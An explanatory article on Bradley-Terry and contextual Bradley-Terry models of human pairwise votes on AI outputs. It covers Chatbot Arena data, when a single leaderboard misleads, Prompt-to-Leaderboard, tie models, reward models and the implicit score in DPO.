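# Contextual Bradley-Terry models of human pairwise preferences

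## Pairwise votes and the Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model that gives each item a score and converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one item beats the other. Statisticians have applied it to chess games, wine tastings and journal citations, and it is now a standard tool for analysing human votes on the output of AI systems. To vote, a person reads two responses to the same prompt and says which is better. A contextual Bradley-Terry model lets the scores depend on the prompt, so a system that writes good code and poor verse can score high on coding prompts and low on prompts asking for poems.

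### What a comparison records

The website Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, is a well-known public source of such votes. A visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed AI systems answer side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad", and then learns which systems wrote the answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 systems between April 2023 and January 2024. About 77% of the conversations were in English.

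Each row in the dataset that LMArena (2025) released records one vote. It contains the names of the two systems, both conversations in full, the outcome (first system, second system, tie, or both bad), and tags for the kind of request, such as mathematics or creative writing. For most purposes, only the prompt, the two responses, the systems that wrote them, and the vote matter.

The prompt can include earlier turns of a conversation. After voting, users may continue with a new pair of systems, which both receive the winning response as part of the conversation so far. About 30% of the votes come from these later rounds.

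Prompts also hardly ever recur. AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a page describing 128,287 items from this data covering 53 systems, notes that different pairs of systems almost never face the same prompt. A typical prompt has one vote on one pair, so counting votes can't give a system's win rate on that prompt. Any score that depends on the prompt must also use votes on other prompts.

Companies that train AI systems also pay annotators for comparisons, and often ask how much better the preferred response is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers commonly reduce these grades to a win or loss before fitting a model. The basic Bradley-Terry model takes only wins and losses, though extensions allow ties.

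### Why people compare and do not rate

An alternative to pairwise votes is to show people one response at a time and ask them to rate it from 1 to 5. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) warns that even carefully trained people use a rating scale differently from one another, and that one person may use it differently on different days. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for Chatbot Arena because they saw no practical way to get a large crowd of volunteers to follow a common grading rubric.

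A direct test of comparisons against ratings needs the same judges to do both on the same material. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts per category. Each expert rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique, and also compared them in pairs on the same aspects. The researchers ranked the paintings by each expert's judgements and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and aspect. Each expert made 612 comparisons per aspect but only 50 ratings. That difference could explain the gap by itself, but Zhao and colleagues report that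 the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements.

Judging paintings is quite different from judging chatbot answers. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) studied a somewhat closer task, judging captions for images, and also found that annotators worked faster and agreed more when they made comparisons. Neither experiment used long written responses, where comparing means reading two texts and may not be faster.

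A win-or-loss vote records which item the voter preferred, but not how good either one is. Lambert points out that the chosen response is often not correct, only better than the alternative. Zhao and colleagues recovered absolute ratings by using paintings whose ratings the experts closely agreed on as fixed points on the 1-to-5 scale. Arena's "both are bad" button also keeps a little of this information.

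### The formula and a worked example

Let every item i have a positive strength w(i). The ratio form of the model is

P(i beats j) = w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)).

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item's odds of winning, meaning its probability of winning divided by its probability of losing, equal its strength divided by its opponent's. An item three times as strong as its opponent has odds of 3 to 1, so it wins three times in four.

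It is usually more convenient to work with the natural logarithm of the strength, s(i) = ln w(i), which can take any value, positive or negative. This is the score. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so

ln( P / (1 − P) ) = s(i) − s(j), where P is the probability that i beats j.

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the vote. The logistic function converts log-odds back into a probability:

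logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at z = 0, approaches 1 as z grows, and approaches 0 as z falls. The model is P(i beats j) = logistic(s(i) − s(j)). Since logistic(−z) = 1 − logistic(z), the chances of i beating j and of j beating i add up to one. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses this as the default form, as does nearly all work on AI systems.

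Take three systems, A, B and C, with scores 1, 0 and −1.

| Pair | Score difference | Odds | Probability that the first wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2.72 to 1 | 73% |
| A against C | 2 | 7.39 to 1 | 88% |

The odds in the last row are the product of the odds in the first two. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) show in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the Bradley-Terry formula follows from requiring odds to multiply this way along any chain of comparisons. Once votes have established the odds for A against B and B against C, the model can therefore predict A against C even if nobody has compared the two.

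Adding 100 to all three scores would not change the table, so the zero point is arbitrary and has to be set by convention. LMArena fixes an old system, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1114 points and scores every other system relative to it.

The unit is a convention too. On the Elo scale used in chess, 400 points correspond to odds of ten to one, so a difference of 1 in log-odds becomes about 174 points. Arena reports its scores on this scale, so many people call them Elo ratings. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that the site's current code actually fits a Bradley-Terry model and only rescales the result to Elo's range. The Elo method gives recent results more weight, whereas the Bradley-Terry fit treats old and new votes alike, on the assumption that the systems do not change.

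### Where the model comes from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the underlying idea in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He started from the observation that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. In his account, each specimen produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and the specimen with the better impression at that moment wins. How often each specimen wins then indicates how far apart the two typical values are. Thurstone defined the scale so that the fluctuations follow a normal distribution.

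The Bradley-Terry model follows from the same assumptions as Thurstone's, except that the fluctuations follow a different bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution. The choice of distribution makes little practical difference. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the simplest version of Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 89% of the time, and Bradley-Terry predicts 88%.

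The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in the late 1920s as a way to score chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, after whom it is named, rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from the axiom that, in any choice, the relative chance of picking one option over another does not depend on what other options are available. Some authors therefore call it the "Bradley-Terry-Luce" model.

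### What the model assumes

The first assumption is that one number per item is enough to determine every pairwise win rate. Fifty-three systems form 1,378 pairs, and each pair could have its own win rate. The model describes all of these rates with 52 free numbers, one fewer than the number of systems because the zero point is arbitrary. With so few parameters, a modest amount of data is enough to rank the systems. But the model cannot represent some patterns, such as a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

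The model also assumes that only the difference between two responses' scores matters. If the scores are one point apart, it predicts a 73 to 27 split of the votes, whether both responses are superb or both are dreadful. People might well be more decisive in one case than in the other, and the model cannot represent that.

The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that votes are independent given the scores. Real votes are clustered, because one person's tastes affect every vote in a session, and Lambert adds that annotators' preferences may drift as they label many examples in a row. LMArena used only the first vote of each session for its descriptive statistics, to stop long sessions from dominating, but counts every vote for the leaderboard. Correlated votes carry less information than the same number of independent votes, so error margins that ignore the clustering are too narrow.

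Thurstone's law originally applied to one observer judging repeatedly. Thurstone thought it could safely be extended to a group, provided the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features of a specimen. If half the voters love long answers and half dislike them, a single score treats their stable disagreement as random wavering.

The scores can be usable even if none of these assumptions holds exactly. Chiang and colleagues rely on a classical statistical result that, even when the model is wrong, the estimates approach the best-fitting scores as votes accumulate, and analysts can still compute valid error margins. But the scores that fit best across all prompts may not fit any particular prompt well.

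### Letting the score depend on the prompt

The contextual Bradley-Terry model keeps the formula and changes what goes into it. For a prompt x and two responses y1 and y2,

P(y1 beats y2 given x) = logistic( r(x, y1) − r(x, y2) ).

Here r is the score function, which assigns a score to a prompt and response together, whereas the basic model gives each item a single score. A four-line poem about a goldfish might score 2 when the prompt asks for a short poem and −3 when the prompt asks how to file a tax return. Scores for responses to the same prompt work as they do in the basic model, so a difference of 1 still means a 73% chance that the higher-scoring response is preferred.

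The other change is that r is a function instead of a list of numbers. One vote per prompt is too few to estimate a separate set of scores for each prompt, so r is usually a neural network that learns from all the votes together what makes a response good for a given kind of request. Fang and colleagues note that this shared function can also predict preferences for prompts and responses that nobody has voted on. However, its predictions for a new prompt are only as good as what it has learned from other prompts.

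The scores can now be shifted separately for each prompt. If r added 5 to the score of every response to one prompt, the 5 would cancel in each comparison and no predicted vote would change. Such a constant is called a prompt offset. Votes don't determine this offset, so a response that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

The context x can include a stated criterion ("which answer is more accurate?") or facts about the voter as well as the prompt, and the formula stays the same.

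### Scoring systems and scoring responses

The same record supports two models, depending on which part of it is scored. One scores the systems and ignores the text they wrote. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model on up to 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes to take a prompt and return one Bradley-Terry score for each of 130 systems. The predicted probability that one system beats another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores for that prompt. If the language model returns the same scores for every prompt, the result is the ordinary leaderboard, a global Bradley-Terry ranking, so the global model is a special case of the contextual one.

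Suppose A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1 for requests to write code, and the scores are reversed for requests to write poems. A then beats C in 88% of coding votes and 12% of poetry votes. If half the votes are on each kind of request, a global ranking would give A a 50% chance of beating C, which is wrong for both kinds.

The other option is to score the response and ignore who wrote it. A network that does this is called a reward model. It takes a prompt and one response and returns a number. Lambert describes a common design, which adds a small final layer to a language model to produce the score.

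| Model | What gets a score | What the score depends on | What it can score without new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global ranking | A system | The system alone | Only systems in the data |
| Contextual model of systems | A system | System and prompt | The same systems on any new prompt |
| Reward model | A response | Prompt and response text | Any response to any prompt |

A system's score for a prompt is available before the system responds, so each prompt can be sent to the system most likely to answer it well. The score describes how the system tends to do on such prompts, and treats an unusually good or bad answer as chance. A reward model scores the response itself, so it can be used to distinguish a system's good answers from its bad ones and to score text from a system that no voter has seen, but only after the response has been written.

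The two options roughly match the two main uses of these models. One is ranking, which requires a score for each system. Arena publishes leaderboards for hundreds of systems in ten arenas, including text, web development and video, with dozens of categories.

Developers use reward models mainly to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train a language model to follow requests, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses receive higher rewards. The reward model substitutes for human judges because annotators could not read everything the language model writes during training.

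A few odd votes have little effect on a leaderboard, because it averages over thousands of votes. But training with a reward model pushes the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

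## Deciding whether one ranking is enough

A global ranking makes one prediction for each pair of systems, whatever the prompt. The resulting error depends on how much the systems' win rates vary across kinds of prompts, and small examples show how large it can be.

### Two systems and two kinds of prompt

Suppose system A beats system B on 80% of coding prompts and 30% of poetry prompts, and half the votes come from each kind. A wins 55% of all votes. A global Bradley-Terry ranking fits this rate with a score for A that is 0.20 above B's, so it predicts a 55% win rate for A on every prompt. A contextual model can set the score difference to 1.39 for coding and −0.85 for poetry, which gives the correct win rates of 80% and 30%.

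The usual way to grade such predictions is the log loss, or cross-entropy. It is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the vote that was cast, so lower is better. If A wins with probability p and the model predicts q, the expected log loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

| Model | Predicted win rate of A, coding | Predicted win rate of A, poetry | Expected log loss | Accuracy |
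|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| Global ranking | 55% | 55% | 0.688 | 55% |
| Contextual model | 80% | 30% | 0.556 | 75% |

Overall, the global ranking predicts human preferences only slightly better than a coin toss. On poetry prompts it does worse than a coin toss, with a log loss of 0.738, and its predictions are wrong 70% of the time.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected log loss of any Bradley-Terry model splits into two parts. One is the unpredictability of the votes themselves, which no model can remove and which is 0.556 in this example. The other is the average gap between the predicted and the true vote probabilities (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), weighted by how often each combination of prompt and pair occurs in the data. That gap is about 0.13 for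 the global ranking and zero for the contextual model.

The overall win rate does not reveal the problem. If A won 55% of the votes in both coding and poetry, the global ranking would have the same scores and log loss, but it would be correct. Only splitting the votes by prompt distinguishes the two situations.

Disagreement between votes isn't enough to show that a single ranking is inadequate either. In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) report that 72% of the decisive votes in an Arena dataset cancel against an opposite vote on the same pair, and they treat this as a sign that the global ranking misleads. But 72% of the votes would also cancel if the better system in each pair won 64% of the time on every prompt.

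### More flexible, but not always more accurate

The contextual model includes the global ranking as the special case where every prompt has the same scores, so with unlimited data it fits at least as well.

The contextual model can predict new votes worse than the global ranking because it has more parameters to estimate from the same votes. By a standard large-sample approximation, each parameter estimated from n votes adds 1/(2n) to the expected log loss on new votes. Suppose A's win rates are 56% on coding and 54% on poetry. Predicting 55% for both raises the expected log loss by only 0.0002. Estimating two rates instead of one adds 1/(2n), which is more than 0.0002 until this pair has about 2,500 votes. With fewer votes, the global ranking predicts better on average, even though it is slightly wrong. If the true rates are 80% and 30%, a few dozen votes are more than enough for the contextual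 model to predict better.

The same calculation applies to a whole leaderboard. Separate rankings of 53 systems in ten non-overlapping categories need 468 more free parameters than one global ranking. Estimating them from 100,000 votes adds about 0.0023 to the log loss. For evenly matched systems, a prediction that is off by d increases the log loss by about 2d², so separate rankings start to predict better when win rates within categories typically differ from the global prediction by more than about 3.4 percentage points. A score function that shares information between categories can improve on the global ranking at smaller differences.

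For the same reason, fitting the training votes better proves little. Moondra and colleagues fitted 388 rankings to subgroups of votes defined by language, task or both, and found that the language-based rankings had much lower log loss than the global ranking. But they measured this on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings. Some groups had as few as 50 votes, while a full ranking of the 52 systems has 51 free scores, so a group's own ranking would fit its votes better than the global one even if language made no difference.

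### The single ranking that best fits a mixture

Someone with a contextual model may still want one ranking for a whole collection of prompts, such as everything a company's staff ask in a month. Frick and colleagues derive it as follows. Let q(x) be the share of prompt x in the collection, and let s(i, x) be system i's score on that prompt. The overall rate at which i beats j is

P(i, j) = Σ q(x) · logistic( s(i, x) − s(j, x) ), summed over the prompts x.

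The task is to find one fixed score g(i) per system that predicts these rates as well as possible. Let c(i, j) be the share of comparisons that pit i against j, and assume that the choice of pair does not depend on the prompt. The expected log loss is

The loss, summed over pairs, is L = − Σ c(i, j) · [ P(i, j) ln logistic( g(i) − g(j) ) + P(j, i) ln logistic( g(j) − g(i) ) ].

There is no need to simulate individual votes, because the log loss is linear in the vote and the win rate can take its place. For a single pair, the derivative of the loss with respect to g(i) is c(i, j) times the predicted win rate minus the true one. At the minimum these derivatives add up to zero, so for every system i

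Σ c(i, j) · logistic( g(i) − g(j) ) = Σ c(i, j) · P(i, j), summed over its opponents j.

The best single ranking correctly predicts each system's total number of wins. It can still be wrong about individual pairs, as long as a system's errors against different opponents cancel out.

With three or more systems, a single ranking usually predicts the wrong win rate for some pairs, because an average of logistic curves is not itself a logistic curve. Suppose A, B and C score 4, 2 and 0 on coding prompts but are equally good at poetry, and each kind of prompt gets half the votes. However far ahead A is at coding, it can't win more than 75% of all votes, because it wins only half the poetry votes. A logistic curve would keep rising towards 100%. Here A beats B 69% of the time, B beats C 69% of the time, and A beats C 74% of the time. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the two rates of 69% would imply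 83% for A against C. The best single ranking predicts 65% for the two neighbouring pairs, which is too low, and 78% for A against C, which is too high.

Averaging each system's scores over the prompts would be simpler, but it gives the average log-odds rather than the log-odds of the average win rate. In the example of coding and poetry at 80% and 30%, averaging predicts that A wins 57% of votes instead of 55%. It can even put the wrong system first. If A wins 99% of votes on a quarter of the prompts and 30% on the rest, it wins only 47% of all votes, but the averaged scores predict 63%. Frick and colleagues therefore refit a ranking to the predicted win rates. In their tests on Chinese-language and mathematics prompts, refitting over 100 to 250 prompts came close to the accuracy of a ranking fitted directly to thousands of votes from the category.

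If every pair of systems meets equally often, the best single ranking orders the systems by their average win rate against all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this for any influence on votes that the model leaves out, and note that this ordering is a known voting rule, the Borda count. If we add one half to both sides of the equation above, to stand for a system's comparison with itself, the left-hand side becomes the same increasing function of g(i) for every system, so a system with more wins must have a higher score.

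The rule can deny first place to an option that beats every rival more often than not. In an example from the same paper, A beats B and C 60% of the time each, while B beats C 90% of the time. B ranks first because its average win rate is 65%, compared with 60% for A. The fitted scores predict that B beats A 54% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

The order also depends on how often people compare each pair. If they compare A with B more than one and a half times as often as they compare either with C, A moves into first place, even though the win rate within each pair stays the same. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that when no set of scores fits the votes, the fitted scores depend on which pairs people compare and how often. Moondra and colleagues correct for uneven pairing by giving more weight to votes on rarely compared pairs, as Chiang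 and colleagues recommended for Chatbot Arena.

### A cycle that no kind of prompt contains

Mixing prompts can also create a cycle. For example, suppose three kinds of prompt are equally common, and the systems rank A, B, C on the first, B, C, A on the second, and C, A, B on the third. On each kind, the best system scores 2, the next 1 and the last 0.

| Order on this kind of prompt | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
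|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 73% | 73% | 12% |
| B, C, A | 12% | 73% | 73% |
| C, A, B | 73% | 12% | 73% |
| All prompts together | 52.7% | 52.7% | 52.7% |

Preferences among systems A, B and C are transitive on each kind of prompt, but overall A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each system wins exactly half its comparisons, so a global ranking gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. A reader of this ranking would conclude that the systems are equally good at everything.

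Allowing for cycles, which the Bradley-Terry model can't represent, would hardly improve on the global ranking if the model still ignored the prompt. Giving each pair its own win rate would lower the expected log loss only from 0.693 to 0.692. A contextual Bradley-Terry model, which uses the prompt, reaches 0.510 and predicts 78% of votes correctly. Allowing for cycles helps more when they occur within a single prompt, because no score function can fit them there.

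### What happens when the mix of prompts changes

A global ranking depends on both the systems and the mix of prompts. In the coding and poetry example, if a share q of the prompts is about coding, A wins 0.3 + 0.5q of the votes. A leads if coding makes up more than 40% of the prompts, and B leads if it makes up less. The leader of a leaderboard could therefore change because more programmers started using the site, even if neither system changed. The cycle also depends on the mix. If half the prompts are of the kind where the systems rank A, B, C, and the other two kinds make up a quarter each, the cycle disappears and the global order is A, B, C.

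On Arena, the mix of prompts is whatever visitors type. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts in the site's 2025 data by topic and found that about 30% concerned programming. More than 1,000 consisted only of a greeting such as "hi there". Voters still picked a winner in 79% of those cases, although the responses often hardly differed. Slightly different wordings of the question "How many r's are in strawberry?" appeared 205 times. Few organisations would choose this mix to represent their own needs. People can also change the mix deliberately. *Leaderboard Hacking* reports that adding votes from one kind of prompt, at most about 10% of the total, moved systems by up to 15 places in a global ranking.

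Rare uses have almost no influence on an overall ranking. Frick and colleagues found that 0.6% of Arena prompts were about SQL, a language for querying databases. If a system went from losing every SQL comparison to winning every one, its overall win rate would rise by only 0.6 percentage points.

Users whose mix of prompts differs from the data's can reweight the votes, multiplying each vote by the share of that kind of prompt in their own work and dividing by its share in the data. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people set such weights and watch the ranking change. However, reweighting cannot add information. Someone who wanted SQL to count for half would have to give each SQL vote about 166 times the weight of any other, so a small number of votes would decide half the result. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking for SQL alone needs 3,000 to 5,000 SQL votes,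 which would take around a million votes in total to collect. A contextual model can work with fewer SQL votes if what it learns from other prompts also applies to SQL.

### When one ranking is the right answer

A single ranking is enough when the decision allows only one answer. A company that must buy one system for all its staff needs the one with the best average on its own mix of prompts, which is what a single ranking provides. It can't act on the knowledge that A is better at code and B at poetry. If half its prompts are about coding and half ask for poems, it should choose A, and its staff will prefer A's response to B's 55% of the time. The contextual model would change what the company does only if it could send each prompt to either system. Using A for code and B for poetry would then give staff the response they prefer 75% of the time.

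Even for a single choice, vote share may be the wrong thing to average, because it ignores how much each vote matters. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises college applicants. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for students from low-income families. A model fitted to the users' votes learns to leave this information out, though having it matters far more to the poorer students than avoiding it does to the others. A buyer can allow for this by giving extra weight to the kinds of prompt where a bad answer does the most harm.

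One ranking may also be all that the votes can support. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) used Arena votes to rank ten systems separately for ten kinds of prompt, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each rank. Many intervals were very wide. For creative writing, Qwen-Max came sixth, but its interval ran from first to tenth.

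Finally, one ranking is enough if the order of the systems stays the same from prompt to prompt, even if the margins vary. If A beats B on 80% of coding prompts and 60% of poetry prompts, a global ranking gets both probabilities wrong but still correctly puts A above B. Avelar Menendez and colleagues estimated that Amazon's Nova-Pro ranked between seventh and tenth for every kind of prompt, so a buyer looking for the best of the ten systems could probably rule it out whatever their prompts. A buyer choosing between Qwen-Max and Grok-4 would need to consider the prompts, because Qwen-Max came second and Grok-4 last on complex coding tasks, while Grok-4 came first and Qwen-Max ninth on creative tasks.

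## Choosing the context and the form of the score

Fitting a contextual Bradley-Terry model requires choosing what the score may depend on and what kind of function computes it. The function usually takes one of five forms. In the table, M is the number of systems, and H is the length of the hidden vector, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. H is usually between several hundred and several thousand.

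| Form | Score | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ranking per category | s(i, c) for system i in category c | M − 1 per category |
| Linear in prompt features | s(i, x) = a(i) + b(i) · f(x) | (M − 1)(d + 1) for d features |
| Language model with one output per system | s(i, x), computed from the prompt's text | The language model's weights, plus M(H + 1) |
| Reward model | r(x, y), computed from the text of prompt and response | The language model's weights, plus about H |
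| Implicit score | β ln( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ) | The language model's weights, with nothing added |

### A separate ranking for each category

The simplest method is to sort the prompts into categories and fit an ordinary Bradley-Terry ranking to the votes in each one. It needs no new software, and the results are easy to read. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) used it for marketing tasks, where participants chose the better of two responses to the same brand brief. It fitted one ranking to all the votes and one to each of three prompt types, called Insights, Ideas and Wild Ideas. In the pooled ranking, the scores ran from 0.18 down to −0.27, so the best system would beat the worst in only about 61% of comparisons. Distinguishing that win rate from 50% takes about 80 direct votes on the pair, and neighbouring systems need far more. Splitting the votes by prompt type leaves fewer for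 each pair, which makes differences within a type harder to detect.

If each subject is ranked separately, a vote on a Python prompt has no influence on the ranking for SQL, even though a system that is good at one is probably good at the other. A stable ranking for SQL alone would therefore require at least half a million votes across all subjects, according to Frick and colleagues' figures.

The boundaries between categories also matter, because each system has the same score for every prompt in a category. A prompt that asks for a poem about a sorting algorithm, for example, could be assigned to either writing or coding. Finer categories describe the prompts better but leave fewer votes in each. A common compromise is to write each score as s(i, c) = g(i) + e(i, c), where g(i) is the system's global score and e(i, c) is its departure from that score in category c, and to penalise large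 departures. The ranking in a category then stays close to the global ranking when the category has few votes, and can move away from it when there are many.

### Scores that are linear in prompt features

A linear score replaces the categories with measured features of the prompt. Avelar Menendez and colleagues use the form

s(i, x) = a(i) + b(i) · f(x),

where f(x) is a list of d numbers describing the prompt, a(i) is the system's score when all of them are zero, and b(i) contains one slope per feature. The features can be the prompt's length, its subject, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers from a separate neural network that gives similar lists to similar texts.

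Each system must have its own slopes, because if longer prompts raised every system's score by the same amount, the increase would be a prompt offset and would cancel from every comparison. For the same reason, adding one constant to every a(i), or one list of slopes to every b(i), changes no prediction. Avelar Menendez and colleagues therefore require the a(i) to sum to zero across systems, and the slopes for each feature to do the same. The formula still has M(d + 1) parameters, but only (M − 1)(d + 1) of them are free.

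Suppose the only feature is the prompt's length in hundreds of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Three systems have the scores

- A: 0.5 − 0.3 × length
- B: 0.1 + 0.1 × length
- C: −0.6 + 0.2 × length.

| Prompt length | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order | A beats B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.50 | A, B, C | 55% |
| 150 tokens | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.30 | B, A, C | 45% |
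| 400 tokens | −0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | B, C, A | 23% |
| 1,000 tokens | −2.50 | 1.10 | 1.40 | C, B, A | 3% |

Four free parameters produce four different rankings. Avelar Menendez and colleagues found that rankings also change with prompt length in real data, when they fitted scores for five older systems, including GPT-4 and Vicuna-7b, to about 55,000 Arena comparisons. However, the confidence sets for the ranks became wide for long prompts.

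As the last row of the table shows, a straight-line model predicts that A almost never beats B on a prompt of 1,000 tokens, even if nearly all the votes came from prompts under 200. Using the logarithm of the length makes the change more gradual. Splines, which are curves assembled from short pieces, have a shape that can be fitted to the data.

The linear form includes separate rankings as a special case. If the features indicate which category a prompt belongs to, each system gets its own score in each category. With other features, votes on some prompts can inform scores on others, because a slope learned from all the votes applies to every prompt. The model is easy to fit because it is an ordinary logistic regression, and easy to interpret because each slope measures how a system's standing changes with one feature. Embeddings make the model much harder to interpret and add many parameters.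 With 53 systems and an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the model has 53,300 free parameters, too many to estimate from 128,000 votes without a penalty on large slopes.

### A language model that reads the prompt

Instead of choosing features, an analyst can let a language model learn them, as in Prompt-to-Leaderboard, by Frick and colleagues. A language model's final layer normally turns its hidden vector into one number for each token in its vocabulary, and the model uses these numbers to predict the next token. Prompt-to-Leaderboard replaces that layer with one that has an output for each system. In the code that LMArena published with one version, the new layer reads the hidden vector at a special marker token in the input. Models of this type process text from left to right, so the marker has to come after the prompt for its vector to reflect the whole prompt.

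If h(x) is that vector, the scores are

s(i, x) = a(i) + b(i) · h(x).

This is the linear form again, but training now adjusts the features along with the slopes. For 130 systems and a hidden vector of 576 numbers, the new layer has about 75,000 parameters, compared with 135 million in the language model used in the version LMArena describes.

To fit such a model, it is convenient to write each pair of systems as a "two-hot" vector v, with +1 in the position of the first system, −1 in the position of the second, and 0 everywhere else. If s(x) is the list of all the scores for prompt x, then

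P(i beats j given x) = logistic( v · s(x) ),

because the product leaves only s(i, x) − s(j, x). With constant scores this is the logistic regression that produces an ordinary leaderboard. Statisticians call a regression whose coefficients are functions of another variable a varying-coefficient model. Prompt-to-Leaderboard is one in which the coefficients are the systems' scores, the other variable is the prompt, and the function is a language model.

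A vote between A and B directly affects only the outputs for those two systems, but it also changes the network that computes h(x), which all systems share. If the same systems win many votes on two kinds of prompt, training can give those prompts similar vectors, and later votes on one kind then improve the scores on the other. A separate ranking fitted only to SQL votes can't use votes on other prompts in this way.

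The disadvantages are that nobody can interpret the learned features directly and that the list of systems is fixed, so adding a system requires a new output and votes on that system. The model also has far more parameters than there are votes, so it relies on what the language model learned about prompts in earlier training.

### Ties and "both bad"

Between a fifth and a quarter of votes may have no winner. In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a blind comparison of chat assistants modelled on Chatbot Arena, 159 of the 1,291 accepted votes were ties and 129 were "both are bad". *RSI Arena* counts both kinds of vote as half a win for each side, which keeps the formula simple but makes two excellent responses look the same as two useless ones.

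Prompt-to-Leaderboard has versions that predict these outcomes separately. One way to add ties, the Rao-Kupper model, requires a system to win by a margin. With strengths w(i) = e^s(i, x) and a tie parameter η of at least 1,

P(i wins) = w(i) / ( w(i) + η w(j) ).

The probability that j wins has the same form with i and j exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. If η = 1, there are no ties, and they become more common as η increases. For scores of 1 and 0 and η = 2, the first system wins 58% of votes, the second wins 16%, and 27% are ties (the sum is 101% because of rounding).

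The version that LMArena describes, the grounded Rao-Kupper model, adds a fixed competitor of strength 1:

- P(i wins) = w(i) / ( w(i) + η w(j) + 1 )
- P(both bad) = 1 / ( 1 + w(i) + w(j) )
- P(tie) = the remainder.

The language model produces η from the prompt as well, so it can predict more ties for a greeting than for a difficult proof.

| Scores, with η = 1.5 | First wins | Second wins | Tie | Both bad |
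|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 59% | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| −1 and −2 | 23% | 8% | 2% | 67% |

The score difference is 1 in both rows, so a basic Bradley-Terry model would make the same prediction for both. The grounded model makes different predictions because "both are bad" votes fix the zero point. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt changes the predicted votes, so the prompt offset is no longer arbitrary. Voters are therefore more likely to find a response with a score of 2 acceptable than one with a score of −1, even when the responses are to different prompts. This requires the stronger assumption that voters who press "both are bad" apply a reasonably consistent standard from one prompt to the next.

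### A reward model that reads the response

A reward model also uses a language model with a new final layer, but its input contains the response as well as the prompt, and the layer has a single output. In the standard implementation that Lambert describes, the software joins the prompt and one response into a single text, runs it through the language model, and takes the hidden vector at the last real token. The score is

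r(x, y) = u · h(x, y),

where u is a list of H learned weights. The software then scores the other response with the same network.

The model does not use the names of the systems, so its number of parameters does not grow with the number of systems, and it can score a response from any source, including a person. But scoring responses is harder than scoring systems. A model only has to identify a tax question to predict that system A tends to win on it, while to score the answer it may have to detect that the answer cites the wrong form.

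The network scores each response without seeing the other, because in a Bradley-Terry model a response's score cannot depend on its opponent. A language model that receives both responses at once and picks one can compare them line by line, but its choices may not be transitive.

### The implicit score in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits a language model to comparisons without a separate reward model. The fitted language model nevertheless defines a score. The derivation, which *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) summarises, starts from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback: to find a language model π that earns a high reward r(x, y) without moving far from a reference model π_ref. A constant β sets how heavily the goal penalises the distance. The best π has the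 form

π(y given x) = π_ref(y given x) · e^( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x) ) + β ln Z(x).

Calculating Z(x) is infeasible because it requires a sum over every possible response. But Z(x) is the same for all responses to a prompt, so β ln Z(x) is a prompt offset. It cancels when those responses are compared and can be ignored, as *Reward Auditor* (2025) notes. This leaves a Bradley-Terry model whose score is β times the log-ratio, and DPO trains π to fit the votes under that model.

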